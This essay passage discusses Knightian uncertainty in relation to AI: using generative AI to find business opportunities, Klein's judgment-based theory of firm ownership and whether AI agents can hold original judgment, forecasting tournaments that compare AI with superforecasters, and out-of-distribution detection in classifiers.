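Generative AI can give a founder many more product ideas at almost no cost. Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin, in *Opportunity Search in the Era of GenAI*, argue that the hard part of entrepreneurship is therefore now eliminating false ideas rather than coming up with ideas. *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination*, their summary for the Journal of Management Studies, describes an entrepreneur who asks an AI system for a gap in the market for health supplements. The data on customers and competitors look convincing. The entrepreneur spends a year and their savings on the product, then finds that there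 was never any demand.

Longer lists of ideas can cause trouble. Suppose a founder has a check that passes 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones.

| Source | Ideas | Good ideas | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Share of passing ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 20 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 30% |
| AI system | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The AI system finds ten times as many good ideas, but the founder can't tell which they are. To get back to 30%, the check would have to pass only about 1 bad idea in 500. This problem depends on the assumption that a smaller share of the AI's ideas are good. If one in twenty were good, as with the founder's own ideas, a longer list wouldn't cause it.

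Ramoglou and colleagues propose a three-stage model. In the expansion stage, the founder uses AI to generate ideas in a chosen area, so that they are likely to include some real opportunities. In the contraction stage, the founder removes ideas that can't work. Showing that an idea can't work is often easier than showing that it will succeed. For example, a founder doesn't need a market forecast to reject a supplement if its ingredients cost 40 a bottle and no customer will pay more than 25. Ramoglou and colleagues follow the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in recommending simple rules of thumb suited to the market. The third part is realism. They put people in charge of the elimination because they think people have a more realistic sense of what is possible than AI does.

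The division of labour depends mostly on that last claim, and Ramoglou and colleagues report no test of it or of the model as a whole. An AI system can also compare costs with prices, and might do so more reliably than a founder who is attached to an idea. Rules of thumb also have to suit the market, so someone must judge which earlier markets the new one resembles, which is the same problem of classification that Knight described.

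Ramoglou and colleagues suggest testing the model with live experiments. A convincing test would have to include some ideas that people or machines had rejected, because ordinary business records contain only launched products. A company could run cheap trials of a random sample of rejected ideas and compare how many good ones people and machines had each rejected.

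## 2006 onwards: Judgment as the reason firms have owners

A group of economists argues that firms have owners because no proper market can exist for Knightian judgment, such as a founder's skill at telling promising ideas from bad ones. In their theory, someone who wants to profit from that skill has to own a business instead of selling the skill to other companies. One of the group, the American economist Peter Klein, now uses the theory to argue that AI can assist entrepreneurs but not replace them.

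### From judgment to ownership

The British economist Mark Casson argued in 1982 that entrepreneurs perceive situations differently from other people. If only the founder sees the value in something, nobody else has a reason to pay for the founder's opinion of it.

*Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm* (Langlois and Cosgel, 1993) connected this idea to contracts. The seller of a used car may know better than the buyer whether it is defective, but both know what a defective car is, so they can write a contract about it. Langlois and Cosgel think Knightian uncertainty begins where people lack such shared categories. A business owner then has to estimate what could happen before estimating how likely it is, and people can't write a contract about results they can't describe.

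On this reading, Knight is concerned with decisions whose possible outcomes are not all known. His remark that competition removes profit only if "all the alternative possibilities are known" gives this some support. But the passage its proponents rely on most, about having no basis for "classifying instances", concerns the lack of comparable past decisions.

Klein (2009) says in *Short Piece on Probability Theory* that the judgment-based theory of firm ownership doesn't depend on any particular interpretation of Knight. Judgment might be impossible to sell simply because the founder knows things that a buyer can't check.

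### Why the founder buys the brewery

Suppose a closed brewery is for sale at 1 million, which is what it is worth as storage space. A founder believes its damp cellars would ripen cheese unusually well, which would make the building worth 3 million. Nobody has tried this. Foss, Klein and Bylund (2011), in *Entrepreneurship and the Economics of the Firm*, list three ways to earn money from an ability: selling it as a service, taking a job, or starting a firm.

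Selling the idea as advice is difficult because a dairy that hasn't heard it doesn't know what it is worth, and one that has heard it can use it without paying. Taking a job at the dairy is also difficult. The dairy can't work out a fair wage without knowing what the founder's judgment adds, and an employee who loses nothing if the cheese spoils may push a weak idea. But a founder who can afford the brewery can buy it without convincing anyone that the cellars are special. The seller will accept 1 million. If the founder is right, the gain is up to 2 million, and if not, the founder can resell the building as storage and lose only the other costs.

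Renting the cellars would be cheaper, but the landlord could raise the rent once the cheese succeeded. A long lease would prevent that, but it wouldn't cover everything. Suppose a mould in the cellar walls turns out to give the cheese its flavour, other dairies want to buy cultures of it, and the lease doesn't mention mould. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership as the right to make the decisions that contracts leave open, so the owner of the brewery decides who may sell the mould. Foss, Klein and Bylund conclude that ownership is a cheap way to secure the rights to an asset's undiscovered features.

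Foss and Klein (2011), in *Entrepreneurship and the Economic Theory of the Firm*, differ from Grossman and Hart over how to treat surprises. They object that in the standard models, an event missing from the contract never brings anyone a new benefit; the mould does bring one.

A founder without 1 million has to persuade an investor. Foss, Klein and Murtinu (2025) argue in *Entrepreneurial Judgment, Uncertainty, and Resource Mobilization* that the difficulty is often that the two sides have different beliefs, not different incentives, and that they can settle their doubts one at a time. The founder might ripen a hundred cheeses in a rented corner of the cellar before asking for the full sum. Judgment is therefore partly tradable, because an investor can buy a share in its results. Klein answers that the real entrepreneur is the person who funds a start-up, not the person with the idea. This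 keeps the link between judgment and ownership, but it weakens the explanation, which began with someone seeing value that others had missed.

The theory also has to explain why owners hire employees. Richard Langlois objected that Knight gives no compelling reason why an owner shouldn't use independent contractors, and Foss and Klein accept that they need Ronald Coase's answer, the cost of making and enforcing contracts. Nobody yet knows the best way to ripen cheese in a brewery, so workers have to experiment and the founder keeps changing the plan. If the workers were contractors, every change would need a new agreement, and any of them could hold up the work to get a better price.

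### Original and derived judgment

*Original and Derived Judgment* (Foss, Foss and Klein, 2006) distinguishes original judgment, the owner's final say over resources, from derived judgment, the discretion that owners delegate to others. The paper calls these delegates "proxy-entrepreneurs".

| Person | Decides | Within what limits | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | To buy the brewery, make cheese and hire the manager | The law and the founder's own money | Original |
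| Manager | Which cheeses to make, what to charge and whom to hire | Cheese only, with 500,000 a year | Derived |
| Purchasing agent | Which milk to buy, and from whom | 5,000 per order | Derived |

A derived decision can be as new and uncertain as an original one. For example, a farmer might offer the purchasing agent goat's milk at half price because another dairy has cancelled its order. The brewery has only ever used cow's milk, and nobody knows how goat's cheese would ripen in its cellars. Buying the milk takes Knightian judgment in the full sense, but that judgment is still derived because the manager could have forbidden the purchase and the founder could overrule them both.

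Employees can also misuse their discretion, for example by buying overpriced milk from a cousin. A lower limit on orders prevents some of this but also rules out some bargains. With made-up figures for a year:

| Limit per order | Gain from good purchases | Loss from bad ones | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| 20,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | −10,000 |

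The founder doesn't know these figures in advance but, as the owner, can try one limit and then change it. In *Internal organization*, a chapter of their book *Organizing Entrepreneurial Judgment*, Foss and Klein (2012) think that firms increasingly need to give employees discretion because markets change faster and useful knowledge is more scattered.

### Klein's argument about AI

The purchasing agent could now be a program. The Mises Institute, an American organisation that promotes Austrian economics, published *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* (2026), which describes business software whose AI agents buy supplies without human review. Klein, who often writes and lectures for the institute, accepts that an AI agent can hold derived judgment but gives several reasons for denying that it can hold original judgment.

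The Mises Institute's *No Country for Old Probability Theorists* points out that a language model produces each word from conditional probabilities based on its training data. The paper infers that the model operates under risk, not Knightian uncertainty.

This doesn't follow, because a model that recommends buying the goat's milk has calculated a probability for the word "buy", not the probability that the cheese will sell. Nobody has measured the second probability, so anyone who acts on the recommendation faces the same uncertainty as someone who acts on an employee's opinion. The inference also doesn't fit the rest of the theory, in which employees with derived judgment deal with Knightian uncertainty all the time. Klein himself notes that people dispute whether AI can produce novelty or cope with an incomplete list of outcomes, and *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur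 of the Gaps* (2026) argues that events are already refuting the claim that AI cannot show entrepreneurial judgment.

His other reason in the same post is that an agent can't hire or fire itself or widen its own authority. He illustrates this with the killer in *No Country for Old Men*, who tosses a coin to decide whether a victim dies. One victim refuses to call the toss because the killer chose to use the coin, which makes the decision his. Similarly, letting a model decide is itself a decision by the owner.

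In *AI and Human Judgment* (2026), an article for his business school at Baylor University, Klein also defined original judgment as setting goals and priorities and accepting responsibility for the results. A summary of his July lecture, *The Economics of AI* (2026), adds that an AI can never decide whether to be an entrepreneur.

A founder owns the firm, chooses its goals and takes responsibility for it, but these roles can be separated. The trustees of a charity choose its goals without owning its assets, and someone with a pension fund owns small parts of many companies without choosing what they do. A manager told only to make money from the brewery might choose making cheese as the goal, and so might an AI agent. Klein could correctly reply that the ultimate goal of making money came from a person, but the agent could still make almost every business decision.

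### The hired chief executive

Whether a decision counts as derived judgment depends on the decision-maker's authority, not on how well they think. Suppose the founder retires and appoints a chief executive with full control of the brewery. The executive closes the cheese business and spends 5 million on a chocolate factory. This is derived judgment, because the founder could have dismissed the executive. The same choice by an AI agent with the same powers would also be derived judgment, for the same reason.

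A commenter on Klein's 2009 post raised a similar objection, that fund managers and executives seem to sell their judgment to owners every day. If the answer is that the owners still choose whom to hire, the commenter wrote, then the claim is "an uninteresting tautology". Klein replied that choosing who makes the decisions is the central problem of a market economy. That may well be true, but the objection still holds, because if original judgment means whatever the owner keeps, no employee could have it, however able.

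Langlois and Cosgel, by contrast, think the top manager of a large company comes closer to Knight's entrepreneur than its shareholders do. Top managers constantly choose other managers, which Knight considered the main part of control, and their pay and position usually depend on the results. By that standard, an AI agent that appointed and dismissed other agents, and that its owner would replace if the firm lost money, would at least partly qualify as an entrepreneur.

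Unlike an AI agent, the executive can resign, defend a lawsuit, or save up and buy another brewery. An AI agent can't currently own property or be liable for damages, so a person or company has to answer for its contracts. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* analyses this relationship using the economics of principals and agents and the common law of agency, both of which developed around human agents. These legal differences matter a great deal to a customer with a claim against the brewery, but legislators could change them.

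### If a machine held the assets

Some AI agents already control digital wallets and make payments from them. In a February 2026 talk, *Entrepreneurship and Free Markets in the Age of AI*, Klein argued that machines can only mimic the judgment and ownership that markets require. His argument works well for an ordinary wallet, since the owner can take the money back. If the agent has the only copy of the password, however, the owner may still have legal title to the money but can't redirect it or dismiss the agent. Whether the agent or the owner then has original judgment depends on whether the term means having the final say in practice or holding legal title.

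Some assets already have no human owner. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and nobody owns the foundation. Its board members direct the assets without any right to keep the profits. They must be people, but that requirement comes from the rules on who may sit on a board. If a country allowed an AI system to run such a foundation, with no person able to remove it, the system would have original judgment by the theory's own definition.

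Owners are more likely to keep their powers but stop using them. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Suppose a founder approves all 1,000 proposals that an AI agent makes in a year. The agent may have learned what the founder wants, or the founder may have stopped reading the proposals. An auditor could find out by adding 20 proposals that any careful owner would refuse. A founder who rejects 19 of them has real authority, while one who approves 19 has only formal authority. The founder holds original judgment in both cases, so the theory does not distinguish between them, even though this difference matters most for safety.

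### What would count against the theory

Original judgment is a matter of definition, but the claim that judgment has no market could be false. AI companies sell their models' answers at published prices, and the founder could ask a model about the brewery for a few pennies. Defenders of the theory can reply that this price covers computing rather than the quality of any one decision, and that the founder still bears the loss if the answer is bad. Both points also apply to a cheap consultant. Stronger evidence against the theory would be a market where buyers paid much more for better judgment about untried projects before anyone knew the results.

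Such a market might be easier to create for AI agents than for people, because a developer can run copies of an agent through thousands of test cases. But a venture as unusual as filling a brewery with cheese doesn't have enough similar cases to test an agent on.

Langlois and Cosgel draw another testable prediction from Knight, that people will have ownership stakes or a share of profits wherever their work needs judgment. AI agents work without either. If companies let such agents choose new uses for their assets, with no owner reviewing the choices, and did as well as companies where a part-owner chose, good judgment wouldn't require a stake in the result. Klein could answer that somebody still owns the companies, so the agents' judgment is only derived from the owners', but then it would be hard to name any result that could count against his view.

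### What follows for learned rules

In another essay for the Mises Institute, Klein makes the stronger claim that under uncertainty a decision-maker cannot follow a formal decision rule and must rely on intuition. If this were true, learned rules could not guide decisions under uncertainty. But the maxmin rule needs only a range of probabilities, and a limit on losses needs none, although someone has to choose the range or the limit.

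The theory of ownership sets no limit on how good a learned rule can be. A founder could exercise original judgment once, by buying the brewery, then hand every later decision to a rule and never review it. Those later decisions would be derived judgment, and the rule might make all of them better than the founder would. The theory also doesn't explain why rules fail on new cases, since it would still be true if they never failed.

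Like Knight's account of hiring, it does draw attention to the decision somebody has to make to adopt the rule and set its limits before the rule is used. The founder can use a second rule to compare ten candidates, but then has to decide whether to trust the comparison.

Klein suggests in his Baylor article that automation could make this decision harder. People learn judgment by making decisions and living with the results, so if machines take over the routine ones, fewer people will get the practice. He offers no data, and owners might learn in other ways, such as through simulations. But a founder who has never bought milk may struggle to tell whether the program's limit should be 5,000 or 20,000.

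## 2011 onwards: Scored forecasts of one-off events

A founder choosing between two advisers, human or machine, would want a record of their past judgment. Knight thought a working life was too short to build a useful one, but forecasting tournaments can do it in a year. The organisers ask for probabilities of hundreds of one-off events, such as elections and ceasefires, and score every answer once the outcome is known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes them as competitions on equal terms that show which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities on which topics.

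Tournaments also supply the group of cases that Knight thought business people lacked for checking their estimates. The organisers group events by the probability a forecaster gave them, rather than by similarity. If about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance happen, the number is informative, even if one event was a coup and another was a merger. Unlike the betting argument, this check tests whether the probabilities are accurate.

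### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily useful, because someone who knows that 30% of a tournament's questions usually end in "yes" can be calibrated by answering 30% every time.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For N yes-or-no questions it is

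B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the example of a forecaster who thought Bashar al-Assad had a 60% chance of still being Syria's president at the end of 2016. He was, so the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If he had fallen, it would have been 0.36. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

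Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If they believe the probability is p but state f, they expect to score

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

which is lowest when f equals p.

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 30 of the events happen:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
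| Gives the average every time | 30% for all 100 | 30 | Yes | 0.210 |
| Sorts the questions well | 10% for 60, and 60% for 40 | 6 of the 60, and 24 of the 40 | Yes | 0.150 |
| Sorts them equally well but exaggerates | 0% for 60, and 90% for 40 | 6 of the 60, and 24 of the 40 | No | 0.192 |

Sorting the questions improves the score by 0.06, and exaggeration throws away 0.042 of that.

### The Good Judgment Project

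In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year series of forecasting tournaments among five university teams. Most questions had an answer within about a year. One of the first was who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, the team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers, who made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events.

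The project won every year. Its best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that such percentages seem to refer to reductions in Brier score. It also quotes Tetlock as saying that the project beat rival universities by 30% to 70% and a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%.

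The organisers assigned volunteers at random to different conditions to test what improved accuracy. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, and that people who worked in teams beat people who worked alone. Each year the project put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. They stayed accurate across hundreds of new questions. If they had only been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average the next year.

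Part of the project's success came from a learned rule that averaged people's forecasts and then moved the average away from 50%, by an amount estimated from earlier questions. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. Moving the average this way makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. Fitting the rule didn't require a set of similar wars or elections, because the rule corrects for how groups of people tend to err.

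Mellers and her colleagues also rounded the superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10%. Accuracy fell significantly, so the finer distinctions contained information. This matters to a founder who should build only if the chance of success is above 10%, although political questions with a one-year limit may be easier to forecast than the founder's.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Tests of AI forecasters need an extra precaution, because the answer may be in the model's training data or turn up in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by the forecasting platform Metaculus, disputes several claims of parity with superforecasters because they rely on questions whose answers were already known. The best of these studies gave a system called AIA Forecaster a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, but it also reported leaked information in 1.65% of the search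 results. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the answer doesn't work. The reliable solution is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answer.

Metaculus does this in its tournaments. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest on 99 questions between ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and a team of ten bots. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions and hid the Pros' forecasts from them. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

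100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

Zero means a tie. The last column translates each average score into an example.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | If the Pros gave the actual result 60%, the bots gave it about |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
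| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though the top four individual forecasters were all Pros.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also uses only questions about the future. Half come from databases of things like share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found leading models well behind experts on 464 Metaculus questions. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google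 DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on the market questions.

The human side of this comparison is weak. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and adjusts statistically for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. According to *The copier line* (2026), an analysis of the benchmark's published data, the human score on market questions is based on only 57 questions. In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, unlike its own teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that the baseline is old and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

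Good Judgment's other objection, that models can copy market prices, matters more for Knight's question. ForecastBench has shown some models the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. A model that repeats the price may score well, but most of the judgment is the traders'. No market trades on the founder's unbuilt product, so a model would have no price to copy. The objection is weaker against the Metaculus results because the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, although they could search for news and other people's predictions.

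The evidence therefore suggests that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are roughly equal on standard questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company explains why he now thinks hard-to-quantify judgment matters less than he had believed. People often use it in place of research that would take too long, and an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour.

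### Applying the record to a new decision

These results are evidence against the claim that one-off events have no usable probabilities because there are too few comparable cases. For many of these questions, forecasters had no long series of similar events to count, but their probabilities were informative. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about one million resolved prediction-market contracts on twelve subjects, found that events happened about as often as the prices implied, even when traders had little information.

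Calibration over a large group can hide errors in a smaller one. Suppose an adviser has given 100 events a 10% chance, and ten of them happened. Four of the 80 political events happened, and six of the 20 new products succeeded. Events the adviser rated at 10% therefore happened 5% of the time in politics and 30% of the time for products. The founder has to decide which past forecasts resemble the new one, so the reference class problem now applies to forecasts instead of events. This can happen with real forecasts, since EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the same million-contract study found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

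A good Brier score is also weak evidence that a forecaster can judge the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1 billion, and an adviser puts it at 0.1%. The adviser has understated the expected loss by 9 million, but the mistake worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008.

Tournament organisers also choose the event, list the possible answers and specify how to tell which one is right, all of which a founder has to do alone. Even with this care, Metaculus discarded 30 of its 327 spring questions. A tournament in 1970 would have had no question about ransomware, so good results on listed outcomes give little evidence about how well people foresee outcomes that nobody has listed.

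Forecasters who expect little to change also have an advantage on most questions. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in that tournament ended in "no", and Metaculus told its bots in their standard instructions that "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for the average question, but a founder is trying to change something, and the result depends partly on what the founder does.

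The founder needs to know how likely the product is to succeed if the company builds it, which is a conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody sees how an unbuilt product would have done.

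Even a correct conditional forecast may not measure the effect of a decision. Companies that hire a famous designer might succeed more often because they had more money to begin with. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. This lets them rerun history, which Shackle thought people could never do, but only in a game whose rules someone has already written.

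Forecasts of AI show that a process can change faster than good forecasters expect. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 such forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. It solved one in September. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so this case alone proves little. But Alexander also says that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are hard to attribute to luck.

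### Years and decades ahead

A new product may take five or ten years to pay off, much longer than most tournament questions run. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. The decline depends on the subject, however. Tetlock and others later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

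Comparing scores on short-term and long-term questions can be misleading, because people may ask easier questions about the distant future. "Will Denmark still exist in 2050?" is easier than "Will the Danish government fall this month?" A fairer test compares forecasts of the same event made at different times, and the earlier forecasts are generally less accurate.

Good long-range forecasting records are also slow to build. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* points out that someone could make hundreds of ten-year predictions today but would have to wait ten years to learn from them. The predictions wouldn't be fully independent either, since one war or recession could affect most of them.

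One possible shortcut is to trust the long-range forecasts of people who do well over short periods. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, partly to find out whether short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts are linked. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on these, so the results give no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

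### Numbers for unprecedented events

People disagree about whether to state a probability for an unprecedented event. The usual alternative is a vague word, which can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and her co-authors, he allegedly took this to mean better odds.

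A stated probability can also be ambiguous, because people follow different conventions when reporting one. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023), an essay about arguments over AI risk, distinguishes two. Under "inside view" norms, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under "Knightian" norms, they first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might give cooperation a 1% chance under the first convention and a 20% chance under the second.

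Ngo gives three reasons for the adjustment: a question may be ambiguous, it may rest on a mistake, or its answer may be something nobody has thought of. Someone in 1823 trying to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 would have missed computer science, even after considering every science they could imagine. Ngo recommends deciding how much to adjust by looking at the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how many of its predictions have come true, rather than by searching the model for unknown flaws.

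If z is the chance that the model is badly wrong, the adjustment amounts to

adjusted probability = (1 − z) × model's probability + z × fallback probability

The fallback is what the person would believe without the model. Suppose someone's model implies a 90% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and z is 30%. With a fallback of 1%, the adjusted figure is 63%, but with a fallback of 80%, it is 87%. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if there are other reasons for optimism.

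The adjustment can change a decision that depends on a threshold, though Ngo thinks it often makes little difference to what people should do, since they can't prepare for possibilities they can't conceive of. Suppose the founder's model gives the product a 12% chance of success, and z is again 30%. If the founder falls back on the 8% success rate of all new consumer products, the adjusted chance is 10.8% and the founder should build. If the product is so unusual that 2% seems a better fallback, the adjusted chance is 9% and the founder shouldn't build.

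Ngo advises discussing the model before the number. A listener who hears "I see very few ways for this product to fail" can suggest another way, whereas "90%" tends to start an argument about whether anyone can know such things. Another commenter suggested also naming the conditions under which the model would break down. A founder could say that the forecast assumes no large company gives away a similar product, and then watch for one that does. Ngo replied that this covers only doubts people can already describe, and that the deeper worry is that the model's concepts may be wrong.

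## 2017 onwards: Can a model tell that a case is new?

A founder can watch for events that would undermine a forecast, such as a large company giving away a similar product. A company that uses a learned rule for thousands of decisions can't check each one this way. It would help if software could pick out cases unlike the rule's training data and pass them to a person. This wouldn't make the rule better at new cases, but the company would know which answers to distrust.

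### How often something new turns up

Two British codebreakers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, found a way to estimate how likely the next case is to be of a kind nobody has seen before. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. In the notation of *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), the estimate is

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ Φ₁ / n

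where n is the number of cases so far and Φ₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once.

Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 business interruption claims. Fires, floods and strikes caused most of them, and 12 other causes appear only once each. The estimated chance that the next claim has a new cause is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, because if we removed one claim at random, its cause would be missing from the other 999 only if the claim was one of those 12. The simpler 1/(n + 1) rule would give only 0.1%, because it doesn't depend on how many causes appear only once.

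The estimate needs a fair number of cases. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error with n cases is about 0.61/n in the worst case, which means a typical error of 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 claims and 8 points with 100.

The Good-Turing estimate shows that outcomes missing from a list can still have a measurable probability as a group. But it assumes that every claim is an independent draw from one unchanging process. An insurer using it in 1970 would have allowed for rare causes that already existed, but not for ransomware, which didn't exist yet. The estimate also depends on how the insurer sorts its claims. If the insurer records causes in enough detail, every claim is unique and the estimated probability of a new cause rises to 100%. The insurer therefore still faces Knight's problem of deciding which cases belong together.

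Like the simpler rule, the estimate leaves out what a new kind of claim will cost. Claims from unseen causes add 600 to the expected cost of the next claim if they average 50,000, and 60,000 if they average 5 million.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) connects the same quantity to machine learning, where it is the share of cases whose correct label never appears in the training data. A program that sorts the insurer's claims by cause would therefore have no correct answer to choose for about 1.2% of them. The insurer has to identify those claims before it can pass them to a person.

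### Flagging a single case

An ordinary classifier can't leave its answer blank. It calculates a score z for each class on its list and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

These probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed classes. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which returns an answer even for a picture of a pizza. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) use the term "closed-set assumption" for treating a model's classes as the only ones that exist. Open-set recognition drops that assumption. The model must sort familiar cases and also mark those that belong to none of the classes it was trained on, although there is no limit to how many unknown classes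 there could be.

The simplest method is to flag a case when the highest probability the model assigns to any class falls below a threshold. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" for methods that flag inputs unlike the training data.

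Suppose the insurer's program knows three causes (fire, flood and strike) and flags any claim whose top probability is below 80%. A claim with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 has a top probability of 41% and is flagged, while one with scores of 4, 1 and 0 has a top probability of 94% and passes. The first ransomware claim might describe something that spread through the building overnight and shut everything down. If that wording resembles enough fire claims, the ransomware claim could pass too. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the raw probability is a misleading measure of confidence. Their method only requires that it usually be lower for new cases than for familiar ones.

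Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random new case as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still gave very confident answers for some of the clothes. This test is easy because clothes look nothing like digits, and new cases that resemble the training data are harder to detect.

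A density model instead learns how likely each possible input is under the process that produced the training data, so a company can use it to flag unlikely inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this method could fail badly. They trained a density model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. In their measure, a lower figure means a more likely image.

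| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles used in training | 3.386 |
| Other photographs from the same collection | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |

The model, trained on images of animals and vehicles, rated images of house numbers as much more likely than its training images. Two other types of density model made the same mistake. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals and vehicles as more likely.

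The most likely single result can be very atypical. Suppose a coin with a 60% chance of landing heads is tossed 1,000 times. The most likely exact sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any one sequence with 600 heads. Yet anyone who saw 1,000 heads would suspect it was a different coin. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to differences in variance, since images of house numbers vary less than photographs of animals.

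A detector needs information about where new cases will fall, and even a perfect density model of the familiar cases doesn't contain it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example with a single measurement in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and new ones follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect density model of the familiar cases gives −2 and +2 the same strangeness score, and its AUROC is 0.86. Flagging high values gives 0.92, but nobody would know to do that without having seen some new cases.

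### When models disagree

A company can also train several models, together called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and check whether they agree. The models should agree on cases where the data determine the answer and may differ on other cases.

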